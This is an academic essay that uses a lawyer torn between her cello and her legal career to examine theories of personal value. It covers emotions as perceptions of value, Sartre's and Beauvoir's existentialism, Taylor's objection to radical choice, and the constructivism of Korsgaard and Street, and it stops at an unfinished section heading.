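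A related objection is that emotions merely stand in for the real reasons, which are what the person saw, heard or believed. Hamid Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, replies that this confuses the reasons that exist with the reasons a person possesses. The thinning of the tone may be a reason to admire the cellist even if no one notices it, but the lawyer's admiration could be what makes it a reason she possesses. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* likewise defends emotions as reasons for evaluative belief against the objection that one can always ask why someone feels them.

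Brady's objection refutes the claim that a strong feeling can settle an inquiry, but not Tappolet's weaker claim that it can prompt one and provide some initial evidence. The lawyer should not resign because of one concert, but she can treat her admiration as a reason to listen again on an ordinary weekday and work out what she was responding to.

A different objection is that emotions come too late to disclose value. If the lawyer admires the cellist because his playing is fine, it seems she must have grasped that it is fine before she admired it. Jean Moritz Müller's *The World-Directedness of Emotional Feeling* (2019) develops this thought into the view that an emotion is a position a person takes towards something in response to its value. Mulligan also treats emotions as reactions to value, and holds that people become acquainted with value in another way. Ronald de Sousa's *Who Needs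 Values When We Have Valuing?* (2022) reports that Müller thinks the perceptual theory is incoherent because it requires an emotion to apprehend a value and respond to it at the same time. De Sousa doubts that the argument succeeds.

Defenders of the theory can say that the lawyer first hears the thinning tone, which is not yet a value, and that in admiring it she grasps that it is fine. Bereavement gives this answer some support, since a man may know for days that his brother has died and take in what he has lost only when he feels grief. Müller can point to Johnston's bored lecturer, who recognises the worth of the course without feeling it. But the lecturer may be relying on what he felt in earlier years. Together, the two cases suggest that people can know of a value without feeling an emotion at the time, but leave open whether they could know of it if they had never felt one.

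Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire suspect that emotions get their evaluative content from elsewhere, such as beliefs, habits and past associations. An emotion would then flag information that the person already had. They argue that a perceptual experience could present a power to cause fear but not a normative property such as being worth fearing. Tappolet replies that people see shapes, which are not powers to cause experiences, so perception is not limited to such powers. This reply removes one reason for thinking that emotions cannot present value, but does not show that they do. The lawyer's admiration may come partly from her teachers' opinions and partly from what she herself hears.

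Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni deny that emotions are perceptions of any kind. A farmer who believes that it will rain and a camper who fears that it will rain take different attitudes to the same prospect. Similarly, a listener may respond to a performance with admiration and a rival with envy. On the perceptual theory, both have the same attitude, a kind of perceiving, but the listener perceives something admirable and the rival something enviable. Deonna and Teroni think it more natural to treat admiration and envy as different attitudes. They describe emotions as felt bodily attitudes, in which a person feels ready to act in a certain way.

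Michael Milona (2021) answers that sight and hearing are plausibly distinguished by what they present, so a perceptual theorist can distinguish types of emotion in the same way. This makes the theory consistent, but not more natural than its rival. Brian Scott Ballard argues in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* (2024) that perceptual theorists must also explain how an emotion comes to represent one value and not another, and that Jesse Prinz, the only one to try, has not succeeded. Prinz treats emotions as perceptions of bodily changes that reliably indicate things like dangers and losses. Tappolet doubts that they are reliable enough, because people fear so many harmless things.

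Under the attitude theory, the lawyer would still have standards, because her admiration would be fitting only if the playing was admirable. But she could no longer be sure that she learned it was admirable by admiring it, and Deonna and Teroni would have to explain how else she could learn this.

### Why this music matters to her

If the suite's worth lies in the suite itself, her brother has the same reason to love it as she does. If Johnston is right about how people use the word "beautiful", she cannot avoid this difficulty by calling the suite beautiful only for her. Perhaps her brother misses its beauty. Johnston points out that an environment may contain different goods for different creatures. Vultures, for example, may be aware of something in a carcass that people cannot discern. Training could produce smaller differences of this kind between two people. But suppose the brother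 hears everything she hears, agrees that the tone is ravishing, and goes home to his garden. He has made no mistake about the music, yet it does not matter in his life as it does in hers.

Some values depend on who is involved but can still be discovered. A dog may be dangerous to a child but not to a bear, whatever either of them feels. Playing the cello might likewise be good for the lawyer because of her training, hands and temperament, which would explain why her brother has no reason to take it up. But then part of what makes the cello worth playing would lie in her, and she could not learn about that part from the music alone. Chamber singing might also suit her perfectly well without mattering to her at all.

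Döring says that emotions evaluate things in light of a person's concerns. Fear of a gorilla whose cage is open, for example, reveals a concern to escape unharmed. A gardener and a hiker may feel differently about the same forecast of rain because their concerns differ. Bennett Helm goes further and holds that emotions help make things matter to people in the first place. On either account, a cancelled concert disappoints people only because they already care about music.

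The lawyer can use this to sort her own feelings. Her admiration at the concert, which her brother could share, is mainly evidence about the playing, while her dread of selling the cello is mainly evidence about what she cares about. Either kind of feeling can occur without the other, since people admire mountaineers without wanting to climb and miss old habits that they do not admire. If she has both feelings about music, she has reason to think that it is worth caring about and that she does care about it. But far more things are worth caring about than one life has room for. If she also admires good legal work and would miss it badly, examining music and the law more closely may not settle which should have the larger place in her life.

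## Values created by choice

If closer examination does not settle the matter, the lawyer may have to choose between music and the law without knowing which deserves more of her life. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people are always in this position. On his view, music has no value for the lawyer until she freely gives it some, so she could not settle the choice by looking longer for a value that was already there.

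### Existence before essence

Sartre presented this view to a general audience in a lecture, *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). He begins with a paper-knife, whose maker knows what it is for before making it. Its essence, meaning its purpose and design, therefore comes before its existence. People who believe that God made human beings think of humans in much the same way. Sartre, an atheist, concludes that there is no human nature, because there is no God to design it. In his view, people exist first and then define themselves by what they do.

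Sartre says that around 1880, French professors tried to develop a morality without God in which honesty and the raising of children would still be obligatory, as if someone had written these values in heaven. He thinks they were fooling themselves, because without God there is no perfect mind to think of a good that holds before anyone chooses it. This is a poor argument against realists, who need not suppose that the beauty of a cello suite depends on any mind having thought of it.

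Sartre's better argument is that people have to interpret whatever seems to guide them. In prison he met a Jesuit who had lost his father as a child, had an unhappy love affair at about eighteen, and failed his military examination at twenty-two. The man took these failures as a sign from God that he should enter the religious life. Sartre points out that the man could just as well have decided to become a carpenter or a revolutionary. But having to interpret a sign does not show that people create its meaning. A doctor has to interpret an X-ray, and can get it wrong, because the fracture is there or not whatever the doctor decides.

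Sartre had given a fuller account in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Jonathan Webber (2023) explains it in *Rethinking Existentialism* with the example of a sign telling people to keep off a park lawn. Someone who values fitting in experiences the sign as a reason to picnic elsewhere, while someone who values defying authority experiences it as a reason to walk onto the grass. What people experience as reasons thus depends on their projects, the aims around which they organise their lives. On Sartre's theory, people have chosen their projects and can change them.

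This freedom causes what Sartre calls anguish. Malik (2012), in *A Book in Progress Part 14 Sartre and the Anguish of Freedom*, compares it with Kierkegaard's description of a man at the edge of a cliff, who dreads both falling and his own impulse to jump. For Sartre, nothing can determine a person's choice of life, so nothing can justify it either. He gives the example of an officer who sends men to their deaths under orders that he must interpret himself. Ten or twenty lives depend on his interpretation.

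Sartre adds that people choose for everyone when they choose for themselves, so a man who marries commits all of humanity to monogamy. This is hard to believe about personal values, since the lawyer can devote herself to the cello without thinking that her brother should too. Sartre also says that to choose something is to affirm its value. But if Watson's losing squash player hit his opponent, he would be choosing something he saw no value in. Neither claim is essential to the view that values come from freedom, though the squash player example shows that choosing something is not enough to make it a value.

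People can escape anguish by pretending that they found their values, which Sartre calls bad faith. In *Sociality, Seriousness, and Cynicism*, Webber (2020) interprets bad faith as a fundamental project that shows in all of a person's other projects. According to Sartre's lecture, people contradict themselves if they will certain values and also say that those values impose themselves on them. That would be a contradiction only for someone who already accepted that values depend on the will. A lawyer who agrees with McDowell that music merits her love may be mistaken, but she is not deceiving herself.

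Any view that values are created has to explain why choosing them so often feels like discovering them, and Sartre can do this without accusing anyone of bad faith. On his account, a person in a park notices a sign without noticing the project that makes it a reason to act. Similarly, a lawyer who made music her project long ago may now see a free evening as a chance to rehearse, and the value will seem to lie in the evening itself.

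### The student and his mother

Sartre illustrates his view with a student who came to him for advice during the war. The student's father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. The student wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His mother lived alone with him and he was her only consolation. If he stayed, he would certainly help her go on living. If he left for England to join the Free French, he would serve a much larger cause, but he might wait indefinitely in a camp in Spain or spend the war filling in forms.

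Sartre argues that no doctrine could make the student's choice for him. Christian doctrine is to love one's neighbour and take the harder road, but the student would still have to decide whether he owes more love to his mother or to his fellow patriots, and which road is harder. Kant's principle is to treat people as ends and never merely as means. If the student stayed with his mother, he would be treating her as an end but might be using the people who fought on his behalf, and if he left, he might be using her.

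The student hoped his feelings would decide for him. He would stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre replied that the student could know this only by staying, so using his love to justify staying would be circular. Asking for advice would not help either. Some priests supported the resistance and others collaborated, so by choosing a priest the student would largely be choosing the advice. Sartre told him that he was free and should choose, "that is to say, invent".

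The argument about doctrine shows that some general principles do not settle a hard case, but there could still be a right answer. The argument about feeling challenges the views already discussed more, because Frankfurt would have told the student to find out which he loved more. But Sartre overstates it, because the student had lived with his mother for years, and what he had already done for her was evidence of how much he loved her. Even if only staying could prove that his love was strong enough, it would not follow that staying created the love, just as hanging from a rope does not make it strong, even if that is the only way to learn its strength.

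Sartre answers that people form their feelings by acting. This is plausible over several years, since the student's love for his mother could deepen as he cares for her. It is much less plausible on the day he decides. Helm's executive, Martin, resolved to care about his family's interests but still did not care about them.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Charles Taylor used the student's case against Sartre in *Responsibility for Self* (1976), a paper that he later revised as *What Is Human Agency?*, according to Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. His target is radical choice, a choice of basic values that rests on no prior value or reason. Taylor quotes Sartre's remark in *Being and Nothingness* that such a choice is "absurd", in the sense that all reasons come into being through it. His objection can be set out in steps:

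1. The student faces a painful dilemma because his mother and his country both have serious claims on him.
2. If these claims had force only because he chose to give it to them, he could take it away by choosing differently.
3. He could then end the dilemma at any moment by declaring one of the claims dead. He could also give himself an agonising dilemma about whether to go and get an ice cream.
4. He cannot do these things, so the claims do not come from radical choice.
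5. If he did create the claims by choosing, he could not already see one option as his duty or the other as selfish when he chose. He could go only by how much each option attracted him, or by nothing.
6. If he went by attraction, he would be following a preference and calling it a duty afterwards. If he went by nothing, he would be making a leap that is hardly a choice.
7. A radical choice can therefore settle a conflict between values, but it cannot create the values that conflict.

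Taylor supports the later steps with an easier case. Suppose a man's mother is ill, he has no rival obligation, and he would like a holiday on the Riviera. He plainly ought to stay. Taylor asks how the man could have created this obligation by choosing. He might just find himself saying "I owe it to my mother", but saying this is not the same as accepting it. He might suddenly feel that he owes it to her, but then it is unclear what he has chosen. Or he might become more convinced of it as he thinks about her, but then he is coming to see an obligation, which is what Sartre denies.

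The second step is open to doubt, because people cannot always undo by choice what they created by choice. If the student promised a friend to carry a letter to England, he would create an obligation that he could not cancel the next morning. Middelkoop (2020), in *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*, thinks the core of Taylor's objection is that Sartre makes the individual the judge of every reason. This helps explain why promises do not answer the objection. A promise binds partly because the friend is relying on it and because keeping one's word already matters. If the student also had to create the importance of those things, he could abolish it as well. Promises show that choice can create new obligations when other values already exist, but not that it can create values from nothing.

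Taylor also argues that Sartre relies on a value nobody chose, that of facing one's freedom honestly. Sartre first says that he is not judging self-deception morally, only calling it an error, but he then calls people who hide from their freedom cowards. If such honesty were valuable only to those who chose it, he would have no basis for calling anyone else a coward for lacking it.

### Choosing without criteria

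Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related criticism in *After Virtue* (1981), aimed mainly at Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*. In MacIntyre's reading, Kierkegaard asks people to choose between an ethical life and a life of pleasure and mood, without any criterion for choosing. Yet the ethical life is supposed to have authority over whoever chooses it, and MacIntyre asks where this authority could come from. Someone who fasts for their health or their religion has a reason to continue when they are hungry, but someone who took up fasting for no reason can stop whenever they like.

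Sartre anticipated the charge that choices like the student's are arbitrary, and answered it by comparing them to painting. Nobody asks which picture a painter ought to paint, or calls a Picasso irresponsible because no rule required it. A picture's values appear as the painter works, in how coherent the picture is. The comparison describes well how new standards can develop, but painters already have some standards when they begin. Picasso could see that a line was wrong because he had spent years looking at pictures and making them.

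A defender of Sartre could add that every chain of reasons ends somewhere. But the realist's reply to Frankfurt's regress also applies here, since a chain can end in something that simply matters without anyone having chosen it, such as the relief of severe pain. MacIntyre's argument casts doubt only on the idea that a choice made without reasons could give a value its authority.

MacIntyre holds that people already have obligations as somebody's child or as a citizen of some country. This describes the student well, since he did not choose to be a son or French. But it does not show that every inherited obligation is sound. The student's father was inclined to collaborate, and loyalty to him would not have been a good reason for the student to collaborate too.

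### Claims from earlier projects

Sartre's defenders can accept that both claims applied to the student before he asked for advice, and say that the claims came from his earlier choices. Sartre himself suggests that when people wish to marry or join a party, their conscious will probably expresses a prior and more spontaneous decision. Webber's account of projects explains how this could apply to the student, who has long made it his project to be a good son, and more recently to avenge his brother. He therefore experiences his mother's grief and the war as reasons.

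Whether this answers Taylor depends on how easily the student could give up a project. Webber explains that projects in *Being and Nothingness* have no inertia and last only as long as people endorse them. Changing one can still be difficult, because projects form a network and people conceal some of them from themselves. But if the student were willing to accept the effects on the rest of his life, he could stop being a devoted son at once, ending his dilemma. Taylor thinks this consequence shows that the theory is false.

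Simone de Beauvoir, Sartre's partner and fellow existentialist, held that projects become harder to change the longer a person pursues them. Webber calls this sedimentation. In Beauvoir's early stories, a teacher named Chantal has rejected her strict Catholic upbringing and tries to treat her students as equals, yet she is annoyed when one of them treats her the same way. She is disgusted when a student who badly needs her help asks for something that conflicts with the values she was raised with. Chantal's new values are sincere, but she would have to act on them for a long time to wear away the old ones.

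Webber argues that Beauvoir's theory explains commitment, which Sartre's original theory could not. A gambler may resolve to stop and then place a bet at the next opportunity, while most people are committed to staying alive without ever having decided to. Commitment therefore cannot be an explicit decision. In Beauvoir's theory, commitment is continuing to do the things that engrain a project. Webber reports that Sartre had adopted her theory by the end of the 1940s.

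Beauvoir's theory gives a good answer to the claim that the student could end his dilemma by declaring it over. If he has spent most of his life as a devoted son, he cannot undo his devotion in an afternoon, even if his own choices produced it. The theory also suggests a different explanation of the lawyer's reluctance to hand her cello to a buyer. She may be discovering a value that she created herself over thirty years of practice.

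But a project can be hard to give up without being worth keeping. Chantal's sense of superiority is as deeply ingrained as any of her better values, but that gives her no more reason to act on it. Similarly, sedimentation can explain why the student feels unable to leave his mother, but not why he owes her anything.

It is also unclear how the earliest projects could have been choices. Webber says children freely create their own aims and tend to keep the ones their surroundings help them achieve. But a small child who tries to please her parents is hardly choosing between values. If people can choose a project without ever deciding on it, choosing looks much like what Frankfurt calls caring, and his disagreement with the existentialists becomes much smaller.

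Changing one's deepest project raises the same difficulty for adults. In an earlier book, Webber took Sartre to mean that such a change is ultimately unmotivated and happens by chance. A review of that book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* disputes this and reads Sartre as believing in free choice that prior conditions do not fully determine. That view is more attractive, since the student's choice need not be an accident just because his reasons left it open. But it assumes that he has some reasons, and a radical choice is supposed to come before all of them.

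### Willing one's own freedom

Beauvoir also argues that freedom limits what people can value. In *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947), she agrees with Sartre that things become desirable because people desire them, and that people should recognise no absolute values outside themselves, but she denies that this makes everything permissible. A God could pardon people's faults and compensate for them, she argues, but without God people bear full responsibility for the world they make. This makes their choices more serious but doesn't determine which ones are wrong.

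Gingerich and Dover's *Freedom and Futurity* quotes Beauvoir as saying that anyone who seeks to justify their life must will freedom "first of all and absolutely". Sartre argues similarly in his lecture that if people's ends have value only through their freedom, they cannot consistently keep those ends and reject that freedom. Because each person's freedom depends on that of others, they must also want other people to be free. Willing freedom is a further achievement, beyond the freedom everyone already has. O'Flynn's *The Creation of Meaning* (2009) explains that Beauvoir distinguished the natural freedom of all human beings from moral freedom, which is closely tied to a person's situation.

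If the argument works, the student could not in good faith have decided to help the occupiers suppress other people's freedom, but it would not determine whether he should stay or go. Sartre accepts this and compares two heroines from novels. Maggie Tulliver in *The Mill on the Floss* gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to someone else. La Sanseverina in Stendhal's *The Charterhouse of Parma* would have put passion first. Sartre calls their moralities equivalent because both aim at freedom. The lawyer could likewise choose either music or the law.

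The argument has a gap, however, because people can depend on something without valuing it for its own sake. The lawyer's playing depends on her left hand, but she may value the hand only for what it lets her do. A despot might also prize his own freedom and see no reason to care about anyone else's. *Beauvoir's Constructivism* acknowledges that philosophers largely think one cannot derive a universal morality from a thin conception of individual agency, and turns to Beauvoir because she emphasises how much people depend on one another. Gingerich and Dover say that, on her view, people who do not will freedom face unrelieved anxiety. This would give most people a motive to will it, but some may be able to live with the anxiety.

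Beauvoir herself saw the problem in Sartre's early work. Michelle Kosch (2026), in *Simone De Beauvoir on Justification and Oppression*, quotes a December 1939 letter in which Beauvoir asked Sartre what she was supposed to do with her freedom once she had taken it up. Kosch doubts that Beauvoir ever meant to derive a universal command to will freedom. According to Kosch, other interpreters attribute such a command to Beauvoir, including Webber, who places her close to Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who grounds value in agency.

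On Kosch's own reading, Beauvoir begins from the fact that a project gives value to the steps within it. Once the lawyer has decided to perform a suite, practising a difficult passage is clearly worthwhile. But on reflection, she can see that she need not have taken up the project, and that it will stop giving value to anything once it is complete. Beauvoir answers that people can justify their lives through joint projects, which involve the cooperation of people they do not know in a future they cannot foresee. The lawyer might find this kind of justification in teaching, if her pupils and their pupils carried the music on. She could not create that justification by her own decision, because it would depend on other people's choices.

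Whichever reading is right, these replies do not restore the view that all values come from choice. If everyone who values anything must value freedom, then freedom is a value they must accept whether or not they choose it. Webber says that both Beauvoir and Sartre considered human freedom objectively valuable and the foundation of all other value. Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against radical choice as the source of every value, but choice can still play a large part in shaping what a person values. The student's reasons may not have settled whether he should join the army, and by joining he could make soldiering central to his life. He would still have reason to write to his mother and to regret leaving her, because his choice would not cancel her claim on him.

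### Working towards a new value

People may also acquire new values partly by choice. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), presents a dilemma for the view that people can create themselves in this way. Suppose the lawyer had reached forty with no interest in music and then taken up the cello. If she did so because of something she already valued, such as a friend's company, her interest would follow from her old values and would not be a new value. If it did not follow from anything she valued, it would be something that happened to her, like a change of personality after a blow to the head, rather than something she created.

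Callard answers that people can work towards a value they so far grasp only dimly, which she calls aspiration. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who wants to love music but finds it hard to stay awake. The student may promise herself chocolate for listening to the end of a piece. Chocolate cannot be her whole reason for listening, because she could get it more easily in other ways. She also has some sense that music is worth more than she can yet hear in it, and she expects to understand her reason fully only once she loves music. On Callard's account, the person the student is trying to become explains her effort, and her present values need not already include the new one.

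This is a more convincing account of self-creation than radical choice, because the student has some guidance and can notice when she is listening badly. But it works best if music already has a worth that she can learn to appreciate. Her love of music would then be largely her own achievement, but she would not have created music's worth. She could also be wrong about the worth of what she is working towards. A recruit to a closed sect may struggle for years to love its teachings, expecting to see their worth in the end, and may come to love them even if they have none.

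## Values conferred by the attitude of valuing

Constructivists try to explain value without appealing to radical choice or assuming that something like music already has a worth that people learn to recognize. On their view, something is valuable because its value follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things. If nobody valued anything, nothing would be valuable, but people who value things can still be wrong about what is valuable for them.

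*Constructivism about Reasons Part 2* (2010) describes two imaginary creatures that Sharon Street, who defends one version of constructivism, uses to illustrate the idea. They come into existence on the same day. One values its own survival and reproduction, and the other values its own destruction. Nothing had value before they arrived, so the first creature has not noticed a truth that the second has missed. But each can now make mistakes by standards that come from its own valuing. The creature that values survival makes such a mistake if it heads for a pool of poisoned water.

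This also lets constructivists escape Taylor's objection to Sartre. They can agree that the student cannot simply declare his mother's claim dead. He would have to test that declaration against everything else he values, such as loyalty and the relief of suffering, and it would fail. The claim comes from all these attitudes together, and he cannot replace them all at once. Street still leaves some room for radical choice. According to *Constructivism about Reasons Part 3* (2010), a person may need it to settle a dilemma, and perhaps to start valuing things at all.

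### Korsgaard's regress

Christine Korsgaard defends a Kantian version of constructivism in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, they need what she calls a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. The lawyer may think of herself as a sister, a lawyer and a cellist. An urge to practise becomes a reason for her because she values being a cellist. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, reconstructs the argument that Korsgaard builds on this idea. With one of his steps divided in two, it runs as follows:

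1. A person cannot act unless she takes some impulse to be a reason to act.
2. She can take an impulse to be a reason only if it fits one of her practical identities.
3. Her particular identities, such as being a cellist, are contingent, so she can ask what reason she has to keep each of them. If she answers by citing another particular identity, she can ask the same question about that one.
4. The questions end only with her identity as a human being, meaning a creature that reflects and cannot act or go on living without reasons.
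5. This identity can give her reasons only if she values it.
6. So she must value her own humanity if she is to act at all.

The fourth step relies on a difference between being human in this sense and being a cellist. The lawyer could come to think that being a cellist is not essential to who she is, but she could not likewise give up being someone who thinks about who she is, because she would have to think about who she is to do so.

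The argument shows at most that people must regard themselves as valuable, and Korsgaard recognises that a critic may ask whether they really are. She replies that value is accessible only to someone reflecting on what to do, and that looking for it from outside is like cracking open a person's skull to find the colours they see. Allan Gibbard, whom Stern quotes, thinks she is entitled to this reply, because asking whether humanity is valuable is just asking whether to value it.

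Stern himself doubts the third step. He imagines a loving son who knows that a different upbringing would have made him a different man. Someone urges him to become a ruthless city trader and stop wasting time on visits to his sick mother. The advantages of the trader's life would count as reasons for him only after he had stopped being a loving son, so he has no reason now to doubt his identity. The lawyer might likewise know that she would never have loved the cello if her parents had owned a piano, but the fact that her love is an accident doesn't give her a reason to question it. If Stern is right, some personal values can withstand reflection without support from the value of humanity.

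### From conferring value to having it

Korsgaard's book contains a shorter argument, which she finds in Kant. When people choose something, they regard it as good. It is good only because it matters to them, so they must take themselves to matter, as the source of its value.

Rae Langton objects that conferring value does not require having it. People can accept this objection even if they think value comes from human concerns. A registrar can marry a couple while remaining single, and a jury can award a novel a prize without ever having won one. Similarly, if a lawyer makes a cello valuable by caring about it, she might do so even if she had no value herself.

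Stern defends the step with the example of eating chocolate cake. He argues that if someone thought their life was utterly worthless, the benefit of eating the cake would give them no reason to eat it. This is plausible because the cake is good only for the person who eats it, but it is less plausible for other things that people value. A nurse who despises herself may be sure that her patient's pain matters. John Skorupski made a similar point when he asked whether there might be valuable things to do even if humanity was worthless. He said that Korsgaard's demonstration would need "contagious magic". Stern replies on her behalf that it would be just as magical for things to have value in themselves. That may trouble a realist, but Langton's objection does not depend on realism, because someone could agree that all value comes from valuers and still see no reason to think that valuers are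 valuable themselves.

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard instead says that when people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, they express a value they necessarily place on themselves. This wording no longer depends on a general rule that whatever confers value must have it, but she still has to show that people necessarily value themselves. Gibbard asks why someone could not regard being a reflective chooser as a burden, and the answer is not obvious.

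The argument may also prove too much, because Satan could use it to show that he must value his devilish nature. Stern avoids this by revising the argument so that each agent must value only their own rational agency. Gibbard worries that this would prove too little, since people would then have to oppose pain only when it affected someone's powers of choice.

To reach morality, Korsgaard must also show that the value of one's own humanity implies the value of other people's. She argues that reasons cannot be private, just as Wittgenstein argued that a language cannot be. Skorupski replies that people can understand an egoist's reasons, and accept that they are reasons for him, without sharing them. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* interprets her as holding that what people universally value is the identity of a potential citizen in a kingdom of ends, Kant's imagined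 republic of all rational beings. Even if these arguments succeeded, they would give the lawyer a reason to treat her clients with respect but would not settle whether she should leave them for the cello.

### Street's version

Street keeps the idea of a practical standpoint but denies that any particular value comes with it. On her view, which she calls Humean, a person's reasons depend on their "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points" (quoted in Walden 2018, *Practical Reason Not as Such*). By her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact is a reason for someone to do something because the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

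A judgement can fail this scrutiny because valuing has a structure that mere wanting lacks. Someone can want a doughnut without having any other attitude. But a woman who values a friendship may see her friend's loan of a car two months ago as a reason to do the friend a favour now. Valuing also involves recognising the necessary means to one's ends. *Applications in Metaethics* explains this with Street's example of a traveller who judges that she has conclusive reason (enough to settle the matter) to get to Rome immediately.

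She knows that flying is the only way to get to Rome. If she also insisted, in full awareness, that she had no reason to board a plane, Street would say that she had not really made the judgement about Rome. If she doesn't know that flying is the only way, she still has a reason, by her own standards, to fly.

The lawyer could make a mistake of this kind. Suppose she judges that she has conclusive reason to keep playing the cello for the rest of her life. Her left wrist has ached for a month, and she thinks it is ordinary stiffness. In fact she has injured a tendon, and she will lose the use of two fingers unless she rests her wrist now. She judges that she ought to go to her quartet's rehearsal tonight.

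Because the lawyer must rest if she is to go on playing music, she has a reason to stay at home, even though she would deny it. That reason conflicts with her judgement that she ought to go to the rehearsal. Street resolves such conflicts by asking which judgement is more deeply the person's own, which depends on how strongly they hold it and how central it is to everything else they value. In Street's example, a woman judges that she ought to eat a bowl of chili, not knowing that it contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Her judgement that she ought to live a long and healthy life is deeper, so she ought to leave the chili. Similarly, the lawyer's wish to play all her life is connected to far more of what she values than one rehearsal is, so she ought to rest. She is wrong to think otherwise, and a doctor who cared nothing for music could point out her mistake.

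On Street's view, the lawyer can discover what follows from her values and the facts, and the results may surprise her. She can also notice, as Frankfurt would expect, that she has cared about music for years. But she cannot discover that she was right to start caring about it. She can criticise her love of music from the standpoint of her other values, for example if it makes her neglect her friends, but if she set aside all her values, she would have no standpoint from which to judge them.

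It is not always clear what belongs to a person's standpoint. Walden describes Igor, who lives in a culture of honour and challenges someone to a duel over an insult. He has absorbed a code that affects which options occur to him and makes some acts look cowardly. Walden argues that such a code can help determine which judgements are correct for Igor, even though it is neither a part of practical reasoning as such nor just another evaluative attitude, like admiring a pianist's phrasing. The lawyer may have absorbed a similar code about respectable professions. That code may give her a reason to stay at the firm if it counts as part of her standpoint, but if it is only a habit of thought, like the horror of divorce that Watson described, she may be right to ignore it.

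### The coherent Caligula

Street accepts that someone could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun, a consequence of her view that many philosophers find hard to believe. A Caligula might value such torture above everything else, have all the facts, reason flawlessly and have no other value that counts against it. His judgement that he has conclusive reason to torture people would then withstand scrutiny from his own standpoint, so on Street's view it would be true.

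Korsgaard could reply that even this Caligula must value humanity, but her reply depends on the step that Langton rejects and on a further step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. Street instead asks people to imagine such characters in more detail. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* reports her example of an ideally coherent anorexic, who values a trim figure more than her own life, is under no illusion about the facts and has no deeper commitment that condemns this value. Street thinks that when we imagine this woman closely, it seems less odd to accept that she is making no mistake. Street's conclusion does not carry over to real people with anorexia, who are ill and usually care about a great deal that the illness threatens.

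This way of softening the result works less well for Caligula, because other people suffer when he pursues what he values. His strangeness may explain why no argument could move him, but it does not make his cruelty seem more reasonable. Street can add that Caligula's reasons give nobody else a reason to put up with him, and that almost everyone else has conclusive reason to stop him, but she cannot say that he has made a mistake. This is a serious weakness in a theory of morality but a smaller one in a theory of personal values, since few people would insist that a man who lives for his collection of old tram tickets must be making a mistake.

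### Relativism and hidden assumptions

Guardo calls Street's view subjectivist because it makes people's reasons depend on what they actually value. People can still be wrong about their reasons, as the lawyer was about the rehearsal, so the view is not the crude relativism on which whatever people believe about their reasons is true for them. But it is a kind of relativism, and for personal values that is mostly an advantage, because it easily explains how the lawyer's brother can agree that a cellist's tone is ravishing and go home to his garden without having missed anything he had reason to pursue.

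The relativism causes more trouble when critics apply constructivism to itself. If constructivism is a judgement about reasons, then by its own account it is true only relative to a standpoint, and a realist can say that it is false from hers. Street answers that constructivism follows from every standpoint, because realists themselves accept claims that undermine realism, including that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If selection had nothing to do with independent truths about value, people could have found those truths only by luck, and most of their value judgements are probably wrong. If selection favoured ancestors who could perceive such truths, the realist is offering a scientific hypothesis. Street thinks a better hypothesis is that ancestors who valued their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not they perceived any truths about value.

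Guardo replies that this argument relies on standards for weighing evidence, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Street is also a constructivist about reasons for belief, so she has to accept that there could be a believer whose standpoint lacks those standards and who therefore has no reason to accept her conclusion. Guardo does not think this matters much, because actual realists accept the standards. Realists can still resist the argument in other ways, for example with Johnston's reply to the evolutionary account of disgust.

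A handout for a Harvard course, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), questions whether Street can do without substantive assumptions, as she claims. Suppose the lawyer judges that her brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and flying is the only way. From her standpoint he has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he really has one, because her standpoint doesn't determine his reasons. To conclude that the traveller in Street's example really has a reason to fly, one must assume that people's reasons are determined by their own standpoints. The handout objects in the same way to resolving conflicts by depth. Street says that this rule merely reflects whose reasons are in question, since we should in an important sense identify a person with their strongest and most central values. But this assumes that people's reasons depend on who they are in that sense, which is a further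 claim.

The objection seems right, because an analysis of valuing can show what the lawyer is committed to but not that her commitments give her genuine reasons. Street could still give up her claim to have assumed nothing and argue that her assumption is more plausible than its rivals. The assumption is quite plausible for the lawyer and her cello, but much less plausible for Caligula.

### Agency and shmagency

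In *Shmagency Revisited*, David Enoch objects to any attempt to derive reasons from what it takes to be an agent. He argues that even if some norms are built into agency, they may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. Someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, but that gives them no reason to play chess instead of a similar game with other rules. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being that lacks the defining features of an agent but is otherwise as much like one as possible. If Korsgaard tells someone that they must value their humanity to be an agent, they can answer that they are content to be a shmagent.

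Some constructivists reply that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. Anyone who asks whether they have reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is what agents do. This may show that the question is odd, but being unable to leave a game is not the same as having a reason to play it well. A prisoner forced to play chess may not care whether he wins.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers a better reply, which is that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a father has reasons to feed his child even if he had no good reason to become a father. This reply means constructivists don't have to show that people have a reason to be agents, but it doesn't prove constructivists right, because Enoch can still ask why agency in particular should give people reasons.

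Street has less to defend than Korsgaard, because she does not try to derive morality from agency. Suppose someone claims to value music but sees no reason to do anything that playing or hearing it requires. Street can say that this person does not value music, without having to show that they ought to value it. Learning that she could have been a shmagent does not help the lawyer, who does value music.

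### When attitudes conflict

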